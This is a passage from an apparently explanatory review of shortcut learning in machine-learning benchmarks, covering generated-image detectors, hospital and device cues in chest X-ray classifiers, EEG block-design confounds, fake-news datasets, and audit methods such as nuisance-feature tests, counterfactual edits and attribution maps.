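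Copying pixels back also creates a boundary between generated and original material, which might have confused the detectors, so Nebioglu and colleagues varied the components separately. Corvi2023 flagged 1% of unaltered photographs as fake, but 91% of photographs that had passed through the autoencoder without any generated content being added. It flagged 88% of images that had the original content restored in the selected area but kept the redrawn background, and 11% of images that had generated content on the original background. It also flagged 10% of images made with a different inpainting method, which leaves the background unchanged and needs no copying.

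Whether the autoencoder's trace is a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. If a latent diffusion model made the entire picture, the trace results from how the picture was made, and a detector can reasonably use it. But the trace does not show that the content is synthetic, because an ordinary photograph gets the same trace when it passes through the autoencoder. In inpainting, the trace indicates only that software redrew the picture, and an editor can remove it without changing the generated part.

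Detectors can learn from the generated part alone, but this is harder. The best of four networks that Nebioglu and colleagues trained on images with restored backgrounds reached 75.3% on new images of that kind, compared with 98.4% for the same network trained and tested on ordinary inpainting. Photoshop's Generative Fill and two settings in other popular tools already preserve the background, and their unmodified output reduced Corvi2023's accuracy to between 57% and 58%.

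## Do medical classifiers recognise the hospital or the device?

Hospitals rarely record sick and healthy people under the same conditions. A patient too unstable to travel to the radiology department gets an X-ray in bed from a portable scanner, while someone with milder symptoms stands in front of a fixed machine. The portable scanner usually sends the beam through the chest from front to back instead of back to front, which makes the heart look larger and moves the shoulders in the picture. Technicians mark left and right with metal tokens or text, and the style varies between hospitals. Tubes and wires from treatment also appear in the image.

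Researchers add another difference between the classes when they pool data. If a collection contains only patients with a new disease, the people without it have to come from another source.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues cite comes from *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, and its pneumonia label also included cases where the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

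The researchers trained the image network DenseNet-121 on each of the two larger collections and on both together. The table shows the AUC on images from patients not in the training data.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

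The network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, well above its result in either hospital alone. The pooled AUC is higher because it includes comparisons between pneumonia images from Mount Sinai and healthy ones from NIH, which a model can tell apart by hospital. About 91% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others came from Mount Sinai, so a rule that uses only the hospital should have an AUC of ½ + (0.91 − 0.20)/2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule and got 0.861.

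The network scored 0.931 on the pooled test images from NIH and Mount Sinai and 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were used as the outside test. It did no better than 0.815 within NIH or Mount Sinai alone, so the drop reflects an inflated pooled score rather than a failure on unfamiliar images. The Indiana score is imprecise (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

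A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens helped but weren't necessary. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would have left many other cues.

The same problem can also arise with data from a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays was taken on the wards or in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards.

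Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia model would exploit such differences by building five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the overall share of patients with pneumonia at 5% in every dataset but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
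| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two hospitals, the network did equally well inside and outside them. Its performance on the pooled test improved as the rates became more unequal, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. Its results in Indiana were lower with all four unequal datasets than with the balanced one, though the intervals overlap. This design is close to the experiments with planted noise because the researchers controlled how strongly the hospital correlated with the label, but they did not choose what identified the hospital in the images.

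### COVID-19 from two collections

In 2020, several widely cited studies trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this arrangement in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 112,120 negative images from NIH and 408 images from GitHub-COVID, which collects images from scientific publications and websites. Their external test set came from the Valencia region of Spain and had 96,270 negative images from one hospital (the PadChest collection) and 1,596 images of COVID-19 patients from several hospitals.

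DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, gives the AUCs from a later version of the study. A network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. A network trained on the Spanish data had an AUC of 0.995 on images from the same source and 0.70 on external images, although both classes in the Spanish data came from the same region. Nine other network designs also did much worse on external images.

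Part of this gap could have come from differences in how visible the disease was, rather than from shortcut learning. Images in publications tend to show clear signs of disease, while the Spanish patients counted as positive after a laboratory test, even if their X-rays showed nothing. When DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19, the gap remained.

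They then swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% for the negative image and fell only slightly, to about 99%, for the positive one. Nearly all swaps of random patches of the same size changed either probability much less. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the probability from about 0.001% to just under 1%. The effects also appeared when they made the same edits to a random sample of images.

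The outside AUCs are hard to interpret because the two classes in the outside data also came from separate collections. Front-to-back images were more common among the negatives in one dataset (40% of NIH against 26% of GitHub-COVID) but more common among the positives in the Spanish data (58.1% against 4.7%). A network that had learned to use this cue on one dataset would tend to choose the wrong class on the other, as in a reversed test. Other differences in the patients' position matched the classes in the same way in both datasets, and in both more of the positives were men. An AUC of 0.76 may therefore understate or overstate how well the network recognises the disease.

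Cropping the images to remove most of the text did not improve results on outside data, probably because so many other cues remained. But DeGrave reports that training on a third dataset, whose positive and negative cases came from the same Spanish hospitals and period, raised the AUC on the first dataset from 0.70 to 0.80 with about a twentieth as many images. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek similarly advised that each institution should contribute both positive and negative cases.

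Who assembles the data may matter too. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that the classes differ in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection built by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections may still contain other cues that separate the classes.

### When the cue is the treatment

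In a pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. Unlike a hospital's marker, the drain is there because of the disease. A model that relies on drains will therefore identify many true cases at any hospital that uses them, and testing it on another hospital's X-rays may not reveal the shortcut. But patients with drains have already been diagnosed, and the model would be useful for finding undiagnosed patients, who don't have drains.

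Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, measured the difference. Two students marked which X-rays in the CheXpert collection showed a drain, and the researchers trained a network on up to 24,000 other CheXpert images. Each test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The table gives the AUC for the largest training set.

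| Pneumothorax images in the test | CheXpert | NIH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with, half without | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

An earlier study of NIH images, which Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite, found a larger difference, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. In both studies, a single score for all patients overstated how well the model would find untreated ones.

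The drain itself may not have caused the difference, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which may also be easier to see. DeGrave and colleagues edited markers into or out of the same images, but Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues compared different patients and did not edit the drains. Testing the model on patients who still have a drain after the lung has re-expanded would also help, since a model that detects drains should wrongly call them positive. Whatever caused the drop, the AUC without drains is the relevant one for a hospital choosing a model. Ink marks and rulers in photographs of suspicious moles raise a similar problem, because they show that a doctor was already concerned.

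### Can today's collections still be told apart?

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to identify which of four large open collections a chest X-ray came from: NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR or PadChest. They took 100,000 images from each, saved them as JPEGs with the same compression setting and scaled them to the same size. They cropped each image to the lungs, covered the top corners, where markers usually are, and put all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set.

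The best network still had an average F1 score of 99.28%. It scored 98.96% with everything except the heart, the lungs and the main vessels blacked out, and 88.62% with only the outlines of the organs, so some of the difference lies in anatomy or positioning. When Dack and Dai shuffled all the pixels of the cropped images, leaving only the mix of brightness values, the score was still 62.52%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Randomly altering brightness and texture during training lowered the score on the cropped images by only about one point.

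Converting the images to the same file format at the end evidently does not remove the traces of what happened to them earlier, as the generated-image benchmarks also showed. Taking the patients from one of these collections and the healthy people from another would therefore recreate the problem of the COVID-19 datasets. But Dack and Dai trained their networks to recognise the source, and did not test whether a network trained to recognise a disease relies on the same differences.

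### Information that is present but not used

Suppose a network reduces each scan to two numbers, d for signs of disease and s for the scanner, and computes its diagnosis as 1 × d + 0 × s. A second classifier trained on d and s can identify the scanner perfectly, even though changing s has no effect on the diagnosis. The second classifier's success shows that the network encodes which scanner was used, but only the weight on s shows whether the diagnosis depends on it.

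Zech and colleagues' five datasets all used X-rays from the same two hospitals, so the hospital should have been equally easy to recognise in each. The network scored better on the pooled test than on the Indiana X-rays only when pneumonia rates differed between the two hospitals.

Souza, Winder and colleagues, in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, asked whether a disease classifier might actually be recognising the site. They had 1,880 brain scans from 41 sites and 19 scanner models, 867 of them from people with Parkinson's disease. Their network distinguished patients from healthy people with 74% accuracy. They then froze the network, replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to predict the scanner model, the site or the person's sex. Accuracy was 79% for scanner model, 71% for site and 75% for sex.

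Site would have been a useful cue, because some sites contributed only healthy people and others mainly patients. Sex could not predict the diagnosis by itself, because about 46% of both the men and the women had Parkinson's. The network still contained information about sex, probably because any network that measures brain anatomy picks up differences between men and women. None of the results contradicted what the researchers suspected, but the result for sex fits a shortcut least well. The accuracy for sex is also less impressive than it sounds, since always answering "male" would have been right for 65% of the test scans.

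Souza and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between the true and the predicted diagnosis runs through a third variable. The indirect effect was about as large as the direct effect for the predicted site (1.50 and 1.49), but smaller than the direct effect for the scanner (0.73 and 2.00). They ran no such analysis for sex, although their discussion refers to one.

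These estimates make a site shortcut plausible but don't prove it, because the predicted site and the predicted diagnosis come from the same internal features. If a healthy person's brain looks like a patient's, the network may wrongly predict Parkinson's, and the new layer may assign the scan to a site with many patients. The two errors would then occur together even if the site had no influence on the diagnosis. Testing the new layer on a network that was never trained on Parkinson's would also help. If it identified the site just as well, we could infer little from the 71% about what the disease classifier had learned.

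Changing what information a model can use gives more direct evidence. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a pneumonia model to be insensitive to the direction of the X-ray beam. This model did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary one, which had presumably relied partly on the beam's direction.

### One block of time for each class

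A recording session can identify a class even when every example comes from the same person and device. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, which drift slowly as people tire, move or sweat. A team led by Spampinato showed six people pictures from 40 classes, such as animals and objects, and trained a network to tell from half a second of EEG which class a person was looking at. Its accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. But each person saw all 50 pictures of a class in a row, within about 25 seconds, and the researchers split each of these blocks between training and test data.

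Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, argued that the network recognised the block of time in which each recording was made. They got 93.7% accuracy with the published code and data, and still got 92.9% when they gave the network a single millisecond from a random moment while the picture was on screen. A response to a picture takes time to unfold, so a single millisecond should have been much less informative.

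Accuracy fell to chance when Li and colleagues tested on blocks that were not used in training. This result is ambiguous because each person saw only one block per class, so the test blocks must have come from people whose recordings of that class were not in the training data, and EEG differs a great deal between people. Li and colleagues also made recordings of one person, which avoid this problem. They could reproduce the high accuracy when the pictures were grouped by class and slow changes in the signal were not filtered out, but every method was at chance when the classes were in random order.

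They then gave all the pictures in each block of the random-order recording the same label. Accuracy rose to about the level of the original study. Because the labels had nothing to do with what the pictures showed, the classifier could only have recognised the time of the recording. Filtering slow changes out of the original data also cut accuracy, from about 93% to 32%. That is still far above chance, so slow drift may not explain all of the original accuracy.

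*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), a reply by the criticised researchers, argues that correlations over time last only a few seconds and that rapidly switching between classes suppresses the brain signals a classifier needs. The researchers repeated the test with meaningless block labels on their own random-order recording and found that these labels inflated accuracy by less than 10%, compared with about 50% in Li and colleagues' data.

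The second argument is reasonable, and it means that chance performance with random order doesn't prove that EEG contains no information about the class. The first argument is a weaker defence of the original result. The pictures followed one another every half second, so most test pictures had a training picture of the same class within a second or two, and a correlation lasting a few seconds would be enough to reveal the label. The smaller inflation in the new recording also doesn't show how large it was in the old one. An experiment could show one person each class in several separate blocks, in varying order, and keep whole blocks for the test. This would preserve the stronger signal of the block design without letting the time of recording reveal the class.

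## How can a shortcut be found without looking inside the model?

Most of the audits described so far began with a suspicion about one artefact, such as silence, JPEG traces or a chest drain. Researchers can check such a suspicion using only the data and the model's outputs. In rough order of effort, they can predict the label from the suspected property alone, relate the model's scores to that property, alter both classes in the same way, or add the artefact to individual examples and remove it from others.

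### Predicting the label from nuisance features alone

A nuisance feature is a measurable property that should not predict the label, such as noise level or file size. The simplest test is to train a classifier on one such feature alone, as was done with the length of the silence in ASVspoof 2019. If the classifier does much better than chance on new examples, the benchmark contains a shortcut. The test doesn't involve the suspected model, so it can't show whether that model uses the shortcut.

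Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, applied this test to a widely used collection of real and fake news, on which published classifiers routinely score above 98%. The 21,417 real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Every article also has a subject field, which has one of two values for real articles and one of six others for fake ones. A classifier that received only the subject had an F1 score of 1.000.

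Any study that gave its model the subject field therefore doesn't show how well the model can classify articles from their text. The result is less informative about models that receive only the text, so Verma also looked for cues in the text. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The training data also contained exact copies of 19.37% of the test articles. Removing the agency's name and the duplicates lowered the F1 score of a simple word-based classifier only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, so the classifier could do nearly as well without them.

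If a nuisance feature doesn't predict the label, a model gains nothing by relying on it alone, but might still gain from combining it with another feature.

### Correcting for class proportions

Verma next split the articles by subject. The training data had real articles about politics and fake articles from three subject categories, and the test data had real articles about world news and fake articles from the other three. The F1 score of the best word-based classifier fell from 0.9905 on a random split to 0.8067 on this one.

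Much of this drop occurred because fake articles were rarer in the new test set (11.9%) than in the random one (46.1%), not because of what the classifier learned. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged articles that are fake) and recall (the share of fake articles that the classifier flags). Precision falls when fake articles are rarer, and this lowers F1.

The published precision and recall imply that the classifier caught 95.0% of the fake articles in the new test set and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the real ones. In 1,000 articles with 119 fakes, those rates give 113 correct flags, 6 misses and 48 false alarms, so F1 is 2 × 113 / (2 × 113 + 6 + 48), or about 0.81. If 461 of the 1,000 articles were fake, the same rates would give 438 correct flags, 23 misses and about 30 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.94.

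To correct for this, Verma kept all the fake articles in the test set and drew random subsets of the real ones, so that fakes again made up 46.1%. The average F1 over 20 draws was 0.9427. Of the 18.4-point drop, about 13.6 points came from the change in class proportions and 4.8 from additional errors.

Average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, depends on class proportions, because a random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of positives. Verma reports that it fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475 and wrongly treats this fall as unaffected by class proportions. AUC and balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, don't depend on those proportions. AUC fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872 and balanced accuracy from 0.9910 to 0.9475. The classifier still ranked the articles well, but its threshold no longer suited them.

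DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, did better than the word-based classifier on the random split (F1 0.9993) but far worse on the split by subject (F1 0.2592, or 0.6886 after the correction), where it flagged about three quarters of the real articles as fake. Its AUC was still 0.9654, so the problem was again largely the threshold. The validation articles came from the same subjects as the training articles, and its F1 on them was 0.9995, so developers would have had no warning. A split by date would not have revealed the problem either, because both models did almost as well on later articles as on a random selection.

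The subject split changes the topic, the section of the publication and the time of collection together, so it can't show which of them the models relied on. Verma also trained the models on the whole collection and tested them on LIAR, a set of short political statements labelled by fact-checkers. Their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57. This is consistent with the models not having learned to judge truth, but LIAR's statements average 18 words and the articles more than 400, so the difference in length alone might explain the low scores.

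### Relating the model's scores to a nuisance feature

The next test uses the suspect model's scores without changing the data. Sahidullah and colleagues first planted artefacts of their own, then used the test to look for shortcuts in the unaltered ASVspoof 2019 recordings.

They measured two nuisance features in each recording, the noise level and the share of non-speech. For each feature, they estimated how its values are distributed among the human and the synthetic training recordings. A test recording with the value w then gets a log-likelihood ratio:

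ℓ = log [ p(w | human) / p(w | synthetic) ]

If a certain share of non-speech is three times as common in human recordings as in synthetic ones, ℓ is log 3, or about 1.1, and if it is equally common in both, ℓ is 0. Using ℓ alone as the detection score gives a nuisance-only classifier. Its equal error rate was 34.14% for the noise level and 20.45% for the share of non-speech, so both features carry information about the class.

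To find out whether the detectors' scores vary with these features, Sahidullah and colleagues fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that also allows for groups in the data:

s = µ + d·y + β·ℓ + b + c + ε

The detector's score is s, with higher values meaning "human", and y is 1 for human speech and 0 for synthetic speech. The gap in score between the classes when ℓ is 0 is d, and β is the change in score for each unit of ℓ, estimated separately for each class. The terms b and c allow the average score to differ by speaker and by synthesis method, respectively, and ε is the remaining variation. Without c, silence could appear to affect the score because a synthesis method that leaves little silence is easy to detect for some other reason.

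The share of non-speech had far larger coefficients than the noise level, and Sahidullah and colleagues conclude that it had more influence on the scores. But within a class, the log-likelihood ratio has a standard deviation of about 1.32 for noise and 0.40 for non-speech, so a one-unit change is ordinary for noise and very large for non-speech. The table therefore also gives each coefficient multiplied by the corresponding standard deviation, which is the effect of a typical difference between recordings.

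| Detector and class | Noise, β | Noise, typical effect | Non-speech, β | Non-speech, typical effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GMM, human | −0.38 | −0.50 | 3.78 | 1.52 |
| GMM, synthetic | 0.07 | 0.09 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| AASIST, human | −0.18 | −0.24 | 3.89 | 1.57 |
| AASIST, synthetic | −0.07 | −0.09 | −1.49 | −0.60 |

The conclusion holds, but the difference is smaller than the raw coefficients suggest. For human speech and the GMM, non-speech has about three times the effect of noise instead of ten times.

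The direction of the effect is harder to explain. A detector that uses long pauses as a sign of human speech should give higher scores to any recording with a human-like share of non-speech. Scores do rise with the share of non-speech in human recordings, but they fall in synthetic ones. The regression already accounts for differences between synthesis methods, so the detectors may be responding to what the pauses contain. Longer synthetic pauses may give them more unnatural silence to detect.

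The regression explains 78% to 85% of the variation in the scores, but this includes variation explained by the class, the speakers and the synthesis methods. The figure is almost the same whether the nuisance feature is noise or non-speech, so it does not measure how much either one matters.

Sahidullah and colleagues also applied the method to speaker verification, where a system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Here the nuisance features were known facts about each pair: whether both recordings came from the same YouTube video, and whether the speakers had the same gender and country. A shared speaker raised the similarity score by 0.534, and a shared video raised it by a further 0.171. Matching gender and matching country each added only about 0.01.

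These small averages can be misleading, because an error rate depends on the few pairs that are hardest to tell apart, which an average effect can miss. When same-speaker pairs came from different videos, the system's equal error rate was 2.63% if the different-speaker pairs shared gender and country, and 0.69% if they differed in both. When the different-speaker pairs differed in both and the same-speaker pairs came from the same video, the error rate was 0.11%.

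Because nobody changes the recordings, the regression can only find associations. If recordings with little silence also differ in some unmeasured way, the estimated effect of silence may include the effect of that difference.

### Applying one transformation to both classes

Changing the suspected property gives more direct evidence. BIAS-ID, the framework of Ricker and colleagues for detectors of generated images, applies the same transformation to photographs and generated images and measures how the scores respond. The score C(x) is the detector's estimated probability that image x is generated. If T is a transformation such as JPEG compression, and l is its strength, the score shift is

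Δ(x) = C(T_l(x)) − C(x)

A positive shift means the transformation moves the detector's output towards "generated". The mean shift is M_R(l) over all photographs and M_F(l) over all generated images. The overall sensitivity is the average of |M_R(l) + M_F(l)| over all strengths tested, and ranges from 0 to 2.

Adding the two mean shifts distinguishes a shortcut from a loss of certainty. If compression only makes the detector less certain, the mean score might rise by 0.2 for photographs and fall by 0.2 for generated images, for a sum of 0. If the detector uses compression as a sign of a photograph, both means might fall by 0.5, for a sum of −1. Taking the absolute value of the sum prevents opposite effects at different compression strengths from cancelling out.

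Ricker and colleagues demonstrated the measure on three detectors, each trained on 800 photographs and 800 matching generated images. Two were their deliberately biased detectors, whose training data had JPEG compression at quality 80 in only one class. The third was trained with random JPEG compression in both classes.

| Compression in training | Average shift, photographs | Average shift, generated images | Overall sensitivity |
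| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, both classes | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Photographs only | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Generated images only | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

The unbiased detector also differs from the others in having seen JPEG compression at every quality during training, which probably explains some of its stability. A fourth detector, trained only on uncompressed images, would have shown how much. The opposite signs in the other two rows are still strong evidence, since those detectors differ only in which class was compressed.

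### Bias and lack of robustness

Ricker and colleagues distinguish bias from a lack of robustness, much as Rubio and colleagues separate shortcuts from domain shift. A detector lacks robustness if unfamiliar images or lost traces make it less accurate, and it is biased if it has learned from imbalanced training data to associate a transformation with one class. Better-matched training data can usually prevent bias, but no training data can restore traces that strong compression has removed.

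The usual robustness test, which compresses all the test images equally and measures accuracy, can't show whether a detector uses compression as a shortcut. If the compression is strong enough to determine every prediction, a detector that associates it with photographs labels every image real, and one that associates it with generated images labels every image fake. With balanced classes, both are 50% accurate, and so is an unbiased detector that has to guess because compression has removed all the traces it relies on. AUC can also miss the shortcut, because it depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't change if they all fall by the same amount.

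The next table gives the JPEG results for six published detectors. Ricker and colleagues tested them on 1,000 uncompressed photographs and on images that several generators made from descriptions of those photographs.

| Detector | Average shift, photographs | Average shift, generated images | Overall sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-Free | 0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | 0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
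| UnivFD | 0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | 0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | 0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

AIDE's result is almost the same as that of the detector deliberately trained with compressed photographs. Compression lowered the photographs' scores by 0.547 on average, so their average score must have been at least 0.547 beforehand, which means AIDE tended to mistake uncompressed photographs for generated images. Compression corrected many of these mistakes, and AIDE's average accuracy and AUC both rose, so it would have seemed robust if only accuracy had been tested.

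Ricker and colleagues suggest that AIDE and SPAI are sensitive to JPEG compression because they use frequency information, which compression changes. AIDE may also be sensitive because of its training data, which combined ImageNet photographs with Stable Diffusion images. GenImage has much the same mix, and only its photographs had JPEG compression.

For RINE, the average shifts of the two classes cancel almost exactly, but its overall sensitivity is 0.150, so it must be biased towards one class at some quality levels and towards the other at the rest. UnivFD had only a moderate bias but was not very good at detecting generated images, so low sensitivity does not prove that a detector is useful.

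Rotation affected all six detectors. DRCT, RINE and SPAI responded more strongly to WebP compression than to JPEG. Enlarging an image made UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI more likely to classify it as generated, and removing the colour made RINE and SPAI misclassify generated images as photographs. The trends were mostly similar on a second pair of datasets, although B-Free was more sensitive to JPEG there.

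However, high sensitivity doesn't always come from a shortcut. A detector might respond only to genuine traces of generation, scoring photographs 0.05 and generated images 0.95. If strong compression destroys the traces, every image scores 0.05. The mean shift is then 0 for photographs and −0.90 for generated images, and the sensitivity is 0.90, even if the training data were perfectly matched. Ricker and colleagues assume that the scores of both classes move towards 0.5 when the traces are missing, but this detector would give any image without traces the score of a photograph.

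For that reason, the shift for photographs is often more informative than the total shift, as it was when Grommelt and colleagues applied compression to uncompressed portraits. AIDE's large negative shift for photographs is much better evidence of bias than SPAI's total shift, which comes mainly from the generated images.

The test takes little effort for anyone who can run the detector. Five hundred images per generator gave nearly the same JPEG results as 1,000. But the test only works for properties that a simple operation can change in any image, which rules out features such as a pacemaker in an X-ray.

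### Editing only the suspected artefact

When the suspected artefact is a visible object, researchers can compare the model's output on an image with its output on a copy that differs only in that object. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the markers on X-rays. Cutting out a pacemaker would leave a hole in the image, so Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, used a diffusion model to fill in what would plausibly be there without it. They call the edited images shortcut counterfactuals.

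The process first adds noise to the original image. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, a separate classifier that recognises pacemakers steers the image towards showing or not showing one, while a penalty keeps the image close to the original. From the halfway point, the program also restores the original wherever the emerging image hardly differs from it, which confines the edit to a small region.

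The steering classifier needs a reasonably clean image to work on. An earlier method, DiME, ran a complete denoising process at every step to get one. Weng and colleagues estimate the clean image directly. A noisy image is x_t = √a·x + √(1 − a)·e, where x is the clean image, e is the noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The diffusion model estimates e, so x is approximately (x_t − √(1 − a)·e)/√a. On 1,000 small face images, this cut the total time from just over 12 hours to 46 minutes.

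Weng and colleagues tested whether the edits reveal shortcuts by training classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% (the balanced case) of the positive examples had the artefact. They then added the artefact to test images that lacked it, removed it from those that had it, and measured the average absolute change in the predicted probability.

| Artefact and label | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
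| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler, malignant skin lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Smile, age | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grows with the correlation in every row, as expected. But it isn't zero for the balanced data, so the editing itself disturbs the predictions. In the pacemaker row, 0.15 is barely distinguishable from 0.12.

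The direction of the change is more useful. Removing the pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 for the classifier with the strongest correlation and by 0.14 for the one at 75%. It hardly changed the prediction of the balanced classifier. The results for chest drains were less consistent. At 100% correlation, adding a drain raised the predicted probability of a pneumothorax by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The edits may have left parts of the drains behind, or the classifier may have found other evidence in those images.

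Each patient serves as their own control, which is an advantage over comparing patients who have the artefact with patients who don't. The pacemaker classifier trained at 100% had an AUC of 0.98 on a matched test and 0.58 on a balanced one. Weng and colleagues point out that such a gap can't identify the artefact responsible. If pacemakers usually appeared with certain text markers, either could have caused the gap.

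Counterfactual images have a similar weakness if the editing software has learned the same correlation. Software trained on X-rays in which pacemakers accompany enlarged hearts might shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker, and even a good classifier would then change its prediction. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues confined the edits to a small region and trained the steering classifier only on images of diseased patients. They acknowledge that some edits still changed more than intended. Measuring the heart before and after the edit would be a useful check.

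### Every test needs a suspect

All of these tests require someone to name the artefact first. Sahidullah and colleagues needed speech expertise to choose what to measure and alter, and they expect fully automatic methods to require stronger assumptions. Ricker and colleagues tested six transformations and note that the detectors may have other biases. Weng and colleagues needed images labelled for pacemakers, drains or rulers before they could train the classifier that guides the edits.

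Even a good list of suspected artefacts may miss one that is spread over many weak cues. After removing the agency's name and the duplicates from the news articles, Verma deleted the words with the most influence on the classifier and retrained it. Without the top 100 words its F1 score was 0.9600, and without the top 1,000 it was still 0.9263. It also reached 0.933 after training on only 543 articles. Some legitimate tasks are this easy, but here the most influential words had little to do with truth. "Said" and the names of weekdays pointed to real news, while "video" and "getty images" pointed to fake news. The classifier had apparently learned the publishers' house styles, which no single nuisance feature measures.

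## Can an attribution map show that a model relies on an artefact?

An attribution map gives each part of an input, such as each pixel of an X-ray, a share in the model's decision, and software usually displays the shares as colours over the picture. The map can reveal an artefact that an auditor had not suspected, such as the hospital's metal token. This works only if the map marks what the model relies on and little else, and if a person can recognise what it marks.

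### How the methods compute a map

Let f(x) be the model's score for one class and x_i a single pixel of the input x. Gradient saliency, the simplest method, uses the size of the derivative:

M_i = |∂f/∂x_i|

A gradient map measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the model's score. If the model relies on a watermark in a corner, the watermark should stand out in the map unless the score has levelled off. Suppose the score depends only on the watermark's strength v, rises as 5v until v reaches 0.2, and then stays at 1. A watermark of full strength (v = 1) determines the decision, but the gradient there is 0, so the map does not show it.

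Integrated gradients avoids this problem by following a straight path from a baseline b, often a black image, to the input:

M_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂x_i dt

In the example, the gradient is 5 for the first fifth of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1 and the method attributes the whole change in score to the watermark. But if a pixel has the same value as the baseline, its attribution is zero even if the model relies on it, so the method can't mark a black watermark when the baseline is black.

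SmoothGrad adds random noise to n copies of the input and averages their gradients:

M = (1/n) Σ_k ∇f(x + e_k)

Here e_k is the noise in copy k. Averaging removes much of the speckle in plain gradient maps, so a watermark should appear as a cleaner patch.

Grad-CAM uses a late layer of a convolutional network. The layer's output consists of coarse grids A_k, each of which responds to a certain kind of pattern. The method averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight a_k, and then computes

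M = max(0, Σ_k a_k A_k)

Some attribution methods compute a grid and enlarge it to the size of the picture. A typical grid has only 7 by 7 cells, so a watermark would show up as a blurred spot in the right corner.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and passes it back through the network. If unit i has activity a_i and its connection to unit j in the next layer has weight w_ij, it receives a share of j's relevance in proportion to its contribution:

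R_i = Σ_j R_j × a_i w_ij / (Σ_h a_h w_hj)

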